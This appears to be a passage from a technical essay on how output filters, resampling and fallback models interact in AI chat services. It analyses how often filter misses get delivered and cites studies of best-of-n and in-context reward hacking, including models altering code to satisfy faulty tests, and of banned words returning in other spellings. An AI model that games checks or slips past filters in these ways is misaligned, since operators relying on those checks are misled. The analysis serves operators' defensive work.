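After ordinary rewinding, all the remaining text comes from the same model answering the same question. It should therefore match the model's style and its plan for the answer. Mismatches in these revealed inserted text. Opus 4.5 identified almost none of the inserted text that imitated its normal answers, and its own resampled text should be at least as hard for it to detect. Experiments with inserted text therefore probably overstate how often a model would disown or reverse a reply that it had resampled.

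But resampled text also differs somewhat from ordinary text. For example, without the filter, the model would seldom have followed the crunchy carrot cake opening with words that turn the recipe away from nuts. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a more surprising token tends to raise the entropy of the next one. The model's wording may therefore be less predictable just after the splice point, though nobody has measured whether this weakens a persona.

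Some repair methods insert text, such as CARE's fixed apology. A pirate persona and a bank's support assistant would both apologise in the same words, and their later replies might copy those words. An operator could reduce the problem by writing a separate apology for each persona.

### What a fallback model takes over

A fallback model is likely to pick up some of the first model's style from the transcript. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) had models take over one speaker's part after five turns of a conversation. The models adapted their style to the context in ways that depended on which speaker they replaced. This would make the change of model less abrupt, at least at first.

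Earlier turns can also make it harder for a model to adopt a new persona. *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) gave models that handle both text and images one personality, then told them to adopt the opposite one partway through the conversation. On a questionnaire that scores traits from 1 to 5, a model told to be low in openness scored 1.0 in a fresh conversation but 2.3 after the switch. For low agreeableness, the scores were 2.0 and 2.3. The earlier instruction and replies were both still in the transcript, so either could explain the higher scores after the switch.

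*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar et al., 2026) measured how switching models during a conversation affects task performance. One model wrote every reply except the last, and a second model wrote the last. The researchers compared the result with a conversation the second model had written alone. They tested all 72 ordered pairs of nine models. On a test of following instructions that build up over three turns, 18 of the 72 switches made a statistically significant difference, compared with about four expected by chance.

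GPT-5 nano did 13 percentage points better when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did nearly 8 points worse when GPT-5 nano had written them. The researchers suggest that the second model often copies the first one's formatting and its good or bad habits in following instructions. These habits are only part of a persona, but users see them in every reply.

Choosing a fallback from the same family may help, though the evidence is mixed. On questions about a story, switching among three GPT-5 models had almost no effect. On the instruction test, GPT-5 nano scored about ten points higher when it took over from either of the two larger GPT-5 models, so switching can affect behaviour even between closely related models.

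An operator could avoid passing on the first model's habits by hiding its text from the fallback model, but that can make the work worse. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through programming tasks and always kept the files the first model had edited. The table shows the share of tasks solved with and without the first model's record of its work.

| Switch | Record kept | Record removed |
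|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 (weaker to stronger) | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol (weaker to stronger) | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 (stronger to weaker) | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna (stronger to weaker) | 81.0% | 75.4% |

Removing the record helped when the second model was stronger and hurt when it was weaker. The Claude apps send blocked requests to a less capable model, which is the case where keeping the record helped. When the model is playing a persona, the earlier replies also show the fallback model how the character speaks and what it has already told the user.

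Khraishi and colleagues suggest adding a short instruction at the handoff when a switch causes problems. The wording could matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 that some of its earlier text might have come from someone else and told it not to let such text steer it. Opus then departed from inserted preferences 17 to 45 percentage points more often. In the tests with an earlier reply, it also departed from 12% of unaltered replies, up from 1%. A neutral note that another model wrote part of the conversation might have a weaker effect, but an operator who wants a consistent character would do better to ask the fallback model to keep to what the character has already said.

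## Whether resampling favours outputs that evade the filter

A service that resamples after each rejection keeps going until the filter accepts something. If the filter misses some outputs it should reject, this can look like a search for them. Suppose the school catering assistant's filter checks only for the names of nuts. It would pass a cake covered in marzipan, which contains almonds. Once the filter has rejected walnuts and pecans, the parent may get the marzipan cake.

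This worry combines three claims:

- Every bad reply that reaches a user is a filter miss.
- Resampling delivers more filter misses than stopping does.
- The model learns to evade the filter.

If a service delivers only accepted text, every bad reply it delivers is by definition one the filter missed. This would be true even if the filter missed only one bad reply in a million, so it doesn't show how many get through. The exception is a service that runs out of attempts and sends the least bad reply, because the filter did catch that one. Resampling delivers more misses than stopping does, because each new attempt gives a bad reply another chance to pass. The model can learn from a rejection only if information about it reaches the model, but a reply can "evade" a filter without any intent on the model's part.

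### How filtering changes the share of bad replies

Let *b* be the share of the model's unfiltered replies that are bad, *r* the share of bad replies that the filter detects and *f* the share of good replies that it wrongly rejects. An attempt produces a bad reply that passes with probability *b*(1 − *r*), and a good reply that passes with probability (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*). The share of accepted replies that are bad is therefore

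P(bad | accepted) = *b*(1 − *r*) / [*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

If a filter rejects a fraction *r* of bad replies and a fraction *f* of good ones, it multiplies the odds of a bad reply against a good one by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*). When *r* is greater than *f*, bad replies make up a smaller share of accepted replies than of unfiltered ones. When *r* equals *f*, the filter is equivalent to rejecting at random, and the share of bad replies doesn't change.

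A filter that detects 90% of bad replies and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones divides the odds of a bad reply by 9.5. The table shows the filter's effect on an ordinary request, where 10% of unfiltered replies are bad, and on a harmful request, where 95% are. A good reply to a harmful request might be the model's own refusal.

| Request and method | Bad reply | Good reply | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
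| Ordinary, no filter | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Ordinary, stop after a rejection | 1.0% | 85.5% | 13.5% |
| Ordinary, resample without limit | 1.2% | 98.8% | 0% |
| Harmful, no filter | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Harmful, stop after a rejection | 9.5% | 4.75% | 85.75% |
| Harmful, resample up to four tries | 30.6% | 15.3% | 54.1% |
| Harmful, resample without limit | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |

The four-try figures follow from an exact formula that Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves for systems that draw up to N answers and submit one that a checker accepts. Iyengar uses it for the chance of submitting a correct answer, but it works the same way for a bad one:

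P(bad reply delivered) = P(bad | accepted) × [1 − (1 − *a*)^N]

Here *a* is the acceptance rate, and the factor in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N attempts passes. For the harmful request, *a* is 14.25%, so four attempts produce an accepted reply 45.9% of the time.

Resampling delivers more bad replies that the filter misses than stopping does, because it produces replies where stopping would return nothing. On the harmful request, it delivers seven times as many bad replies and seven times as many good ones. Both methods therefore send two bad replies for every good one, so resampling doesn't favour bad replies. The extra replies are worthwhile on ordinary requests, where almost all of them are good. They are less worthwhile on harmful requests, where two-thirds of them are bad and the user loses little if the service returns nothing.

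### What people found in filtered text

The formula predicts that a filter which flags bad text more often than good text will leave less bad text in the output, even with resampling. Welbl and colleagues tested this with human raters. Their toxicity filter allowed four attempts and had a strict pass mark. They also measured the result with Perspective, a toxicity classifier that many websites use for comments, rather than with the filter itself.

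The team generated 25 continuations for each prompt. The chance that at least one scored above 0.5 on Perspective fell from 87% to 31% with toxic prompts and from 44% to 5% with non-toxic prompts. At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per setting. Their average toxicity ratings also fell, broadly in step with the automatic scores. If resampling had mainly replaced obvious toxicity with toxicity that the classifiers could not detect, the human ratings should have stayed high.

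The raters also scored grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt. For every method the team tried, grammar ratings were within 4% of the unmodified model's, and the other two were within 1%. This is useful evidence on coherence because it comes from people, though it covers short continuations and not chat.

After the strongest interventions, raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be false alarms. These interventions also included filtering the training data and steering the model's internal state, so resampling was not the only cause. One likely explanation is that the filter and Perspective agree about plainly toxic text, so removing it leaves the cases where they disagree, including harmless text that Perspective wrongly flags. In the output of a model trained on heavily filtered data, 30.2% of texts scoring above 0.5 contained the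 word "gay".

The high-scoring continuations that survived were thus less toxic than their scores suggested, which is the opposite of evasion. But the experiment provides less evidence about toxic text with low scores, because the team deliberately picked many high-scoring continuations for the raters. The team corrected for this in the averages, but the raters still read relatively few low-scoring texts, where the filter's misses would be. Automatic measures do not make up for this, because a classifier similar to the filter will tend to miss the same things, and average loss per token barely changes even when the filter is strong.

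### When misses cluster by prompt

The table above assumes that the filter is equally likely to miss any bad reply to a given request. An operator who puts rates averaged across all requests into the formula can get a result that is far too high or far too low.

One reason is that the bad rate varies between prompts. Suppose nine requests in ten are ordinary and one is harmful, with the rates in the table. The average bad rate is 18.5%, so the formula predicts that 2.3% of accepted replies will be bad, which is correct for a service that stops after a rejection. With unlimited resampling, 7.7% of accepted replies are bad, and 87% of those go to the harmful requests. This is because a service that stops gives no accepted reply to most harmful requests, while one that resamples keeps trying until each of them has one.

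In real tasks, success rates vary widely between problems. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B has an average solve rate of 27% on a set of 128 competition mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve about 96% of them. At the measured solve rates, ten attempts would solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

The detection rate can also vary between prompts, which has the opposite effect. Suppose that for one harmful request in ten the filter detects none of the bad replies, and for the other nine it detects all of them. It still detects 90% of bad replies on average, and stopping still delivers a bad reply on 9.5% of harmful requests. But unlimited resampling now delivers one on 9.5% as well, instead of 66.7%. Resampling adds little here because no bad reply can get through on the nine requests, however many attempts there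 are, and on the tenth the first attempt usually delivers one anyway.

Evidence from checkers for mathematical answers suggests that their errors cluster strongly by question. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, collected eight answers from Qwen2.5 1.5B to each of 24,998 questions. The checker's errors on answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts give about as much information on the error rate as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units attached and 0.69 for answers containing square roots. Part of the correlation may arise because some questions are harder than others. The errors also include correct answers that the checker rejected, so the figure does not measure only wrong answers that it accepted.

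Clustering also limits how much a second filter helps. In the harmful example, a second filter with the same error rates but independent errors would reduce the bad share under unlimited resampling from 66.7% to 17.4%, while one with the same blind spots would leave it unchanged. Judges based on language models seem to share more blind spots than an operator might hope, since Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on one mathematics test got past at least six of eight such judges.

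Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyses a system that checks one answer repeatedly and returns it only if it passes every time. The wrong answers that pass the early checks are the ones most likely to pass the later ones. In one example, half the answers start out wrong, each check passes 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks' errors were independent, 99.8% of the answers that pass five checks would be right. With the correlation, the figure is 95.3%, or about 20 times as many errors. Han's results are theoretical, with simulated data, but they suggest that operators gain more from adding a different kind of check than from adding another of the same kind.

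### Why later acceptances are less reliable

Each new attempt at the same prompt has the same chance of producing a bad reply that passes the filter. But across many prompts, replies accepted on a late attempt are worse than replies accepted on the first. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this with programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the short set of tests that comes with each problem as the filter, and a much larger set to check whether programs were correct.

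They attribute this to easy problems dropping out early. A language model usually solves these in its first few attempts, so most of the remaining problems are hard, and most programs that pass the tests on those problems are wrong. They also built a simple mathematical model using figures observed for Llama 3.1 8B. It assumes that 58% of problems are easy and the language model solves them 87% of the time, while 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. Those figures give the following results.

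| Attempt | Problems that reach it | Hard problems among them | Accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 42% | 16% |
| Second | 33% | 83% | 42% |
| Third | 18% | 97% | 58% |

If the system stops after one attempt, it delivers a correct program for 56% of problems and a wrong one for 11%. If it resamples until something passes, those figures rise to 72% and 28%. The third attempt is more likely to deliver a wrong program (21%) than a correct one (15%). If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, even ignoring the computation that more attempts would take.

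The experiments with real programs led to a similar recommendation. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama and Code Llama models they compared. The miss rate rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama, and they could not explain the difference.

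Imperfect tests also limit accuracy. With unlimited attempts, a system's accuracy on a problem approaches the share of accepted programs that are correct, which more attempts can't raise. This limit was lower for weaker models because a larger share of their accepted programs were wrong. Several could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts.

These misses did not require any attempt to fool the tests. One problem was to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A small model's program also rounded every number down to a whole number, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

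*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. Experts examined accepted solutions to problems grouped by how many attempts the model needed before a checker accepted one. They judged 28% of the solutions wrong when the model needed two attempts, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. Qwen2.5 72B, acting as a judge, found only about a quarter as many wrong solutions in each group. An operator relying on that judge would have seen the trend but greatly underestimated how many wrong solutions the checker had accepted.

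In chat, repeated rejections similarly suggest that the filter is likely to miss a harmful reply to that request. In the mixture of nine ordinary requests to one harmful one, 86% of ordinary requests produce an accepted reply on the first attempt. Among all requests whose first reply is rejected, 41% are harmful. Among those rejected three more times, more than 99% are. With a low retry limit, an operator would avoid delivering many harmful replies that the filter would miss, and would lose very few good ones.

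### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the reply with the best score, can favour filter misses in a way that plain resampling can't. Iyengar shows that as the number of candidates grows, its accuracy depends only on the highest-scoring replies.

Suppose 10% of a model's replies are bad, and that 1% of good replies and 2% of bad ones get the highest possible score. If the system samples enough candidates and returns the one with the highest score, its choice will almost always come from this top-scoring group, about 18% of which is bad. The system would then do worse than one with no filter, even if the score were accurate everywhere else. This is an extreme form of the over-optimization that guided search can cause.

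*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested top-score selection on a simulated robot arm. A model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers then made the scoring simulator inaccurate, for example by randomly shifting the positions of objects or making the arm respond too strongly to commands. They left the robot's actual surroundings unchanged, so they could compare predicted and actual results.

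| Tasks and scorer | Number of candidates | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 tasks, accurate scorer | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60 tasks, faulty scorers | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Hardest human-safety tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Easiest obstacle tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |

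With faulty scorers, more candidates still helped on average, but most of the safety improvement disappeared. The last two rows show groups in which more candidates made the results worse. The researchers picked these groups after seeing the results, and each percentage comes from only 50 runs, so the groups are examples, not typical cases. When the researchers repeated the comparison with more runs, the percentage for the human-safety tasks still fell (from 77% to 64%), but the pattern in the obstacle tasks was weaker.

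Khattar and colleagues also counted misses directly. Their rule discarded every action the scorer predicted to be unsafe, then chose the remaining action that made the most progress. With errors in the predicted positions and five candidates, the rule chose an unsafe action 95 times and rejected every candidate 268 times. With 75 candidates, it chose an unsafe action 161 times and never rejected them all. Some of the 66 extra misses may therefore have replaced cases in which the robot would have done nothing, just as resampling replaces refusals in chat.

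Fewer refusals can't explain the whole effect. For the two kinds of error in how the arm responded, the robot used the ordinary combined score and always acted, yet misses rose from 17 to 50 for one and from 16 to 42 for the other as the number of candidates grew. Choosing randomly among the candidates, weighted towards higher scores, partly reversed the damage. For one kind of error, it raised safe completion with 75 candidates from 48.7% to 53.0%, but no single setting worked best for every kind.

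A chat service can greatly reduce the influence of a few extreme scoring errors by delivering the first reply that passes the filter instead of the one with the best score. This gives up some quality.

### Near-spellings of banned words

In the simplest case, the filter bans specific words, and the replacement can be nearly the same as the rejected text. Suppose that after "Fold in a cup of chopped", the catering model writes "walnuts" 98% of the time, "dates" 1.9% of the time and the misspelling "wallnuts" 0.1% of the time. If the filter rejects only the correct spelling, "dates" rises to 95% and "wallnuts" to 5%. Both become 50 times as common. The most likely alternatives to a banned word often include other ways of writing it, because they fit the same sentence and request.

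Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often banned words reappear in translation from English into Czech, where most words have many endings. They banned words that the model had used in a first translation but that did not appear in a human one. In the second translation, 9% of the banned words reappeared unchanged, and 34% reappeared either unchanged or in another form. One translation replaced "diskusi" (discussion) with "diskuzi", an alternative spelling.

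These figures come from a model that Jon and colleagues trained to take a list of banned words as input and avoid them, not from rejection or masking. The rate could be higher or lower when the model isn't given the list, and it would probably be lower in English, which has fewer word endings than Czech. Some bans were also unreasonable. For example, the model could hardly translate "two-thirds majority" without the Czech word for "two-thirds".

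Broader bans did not solve the problem. The team trained another model with word stems in place of full words, so that one ban would cover every ending. The gap between exact repeats and all forms narrowed from 25 percentage points to 17, but the share of banned words that came back in some form rose from 34% to 39%. The translations also matched the human versions less closely.

How much evasion matters depends on why the operator banned the word. A different ending may be fine if the aim is to vary the style. But if the ban protects a child with an allergy, a recipe that lists "wallnuts" is as dangerous as one that lists "walnuts". The filter then has to judge meaning, and it will miss some cases and raise false alarms, as a classifier does.

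### Why the model does not learn from a rejection

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, but ordinary use leaves them unchanged. When a service rejects a reply, erases it and samples again, the model receives the same input as before, with no sign that a filter exists, and computes the same probabilities. Its tenth attempt is therefore as likely to be a miss as its first.

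The filtered system delivers fewer bad replies than the model would alone, and all the bad replies it delivers are ones the filter missed. This pattern would appear even if the model drew its replies from a fixed list, but someone who sees only the delivered text could easily conclude that the model had adapted.

An operator can tell selection from learning by recording the text of every attempt. If the service only selects, every attempt at a given prompt will have the same chances of producing caught, missed or good text. The share of misses will then rise with the number of attempts only when the operator pools different prompts, as happened in the programming experiments. A rise for a single prompt would mean that information about earlier attempts was reaching the model.

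### When the model sees its rejections

Some services leave the rejected text in the model's input or add a note explaining the rejection. The model's weights stay fixed, but its output probabilities can now change between attempts. If the catering service adds a note that the filter rejected "walnuts", the model becomes more likely to leave out nuts, but also more likely to choose marzipan, which contains almonds. Both responses pass the filter.

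Researchers call the harmful version in-context reward hacking. *COBALT* (2026) studied it in programming by giving models feedback from faulty tests. Even the latest models often changed their code to satisfy the incorrect feedback. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced the problem but did not remove it. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) similarly reports that when one model judges another's repeated revisions, the judge's score can keep rising while the true quality falls.

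Feedback does not always lead the model to evade the filter. In the CARE experiments, showing the model its flagged reply and asking for self-criticism produced fewer harmful replies than erasing the reply. This may be because asking the model to reconsider whether a reply is harmful directs it to the operator's aim, whereas a list of failed tests or flagged words shows it what the check detects. Each further round also gives the model more information about the check. No experiment has compared these kinds of feedback in filtered chat, so an operator who wants to use them should have people review a sample of the replies accepted after several rounds.

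### When accepted replies become training data

Training a model on accepted replies can carry the filter's errors into its weights. Suppose a developer trains a model until it exactly reproduces the distribution of accepted replies. The share of bad replies falls from 10% to 1.2% on the ordinary request and from 95% to 66.7% on the harmful one. Unlimited resampling gives the same shares, but the newly trained model produces them on the first attempt.

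The filter is then no longer useful, because every bad reply the new model writes is of a kind the filter accepts. If the filter is deterministic, it will reject nothing, so another round of filtering and training won't change the model. An operator who watched only the rejection rate would see it fall to zero and might think the problem was solved. Finding the remaining bad replies would require a different filter or human review.

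Reinforcement learning can favour evasive outputs more strongly than resampling does, because it makes a model more likely to write whatever earns the most reward. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error a checker makes matters more than how often it makes errors. Random errors mostly slow learning down. In one study, a model still reached 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% without errors. Errors that the model can learn to trigger are far more damaging. In another study, a checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. A flaw that worked only half the time did not have this effect, because using it gave the model too little advantage.

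A model learns to evade a filter, in the full sense, when it begins to write text that it would seldom have written before, because that text passes the filter. Resampling with fixed weights can raise the share of such text only by removing other replies, which raises the share of good replies by the same factor.

More attempts per prompt can also make the training data worse, since outputs accepted after many attempts are more often ones the filter should have rejected. Rao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. With two attempts per problem, they obtained 5,246 pairs, and the trained model averaged 21.7% on five mathematics tests. With 16 attempts, they obtained 16,241 pairs, but the average was 20.7%. The difference is small, about twice the larger reported margin of error, but three times as much data brought no benefit. The extra solutions were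 also ones the model was unlikely to write, which makes them harder to learn from even when correct.

Training on rejections is safer when the rule is exact and the developer controls what replaces the rejected text. Each time their cliché filter rewound the text, Paech and colleagues created a training example containing the story so far, the first token of the banned phrase and several acceptable alternatives. For the overused name "Elara", the alternatives included "Nadia" and "Freya". The training raised the probability of the alternatives and kept the probabilities of other tokens close to their original values. This limits unexpected replacements. However, the reported success rate covers only phrases on the list, so it would not fall if the model produced a new cliché or a slight variation on an old one.
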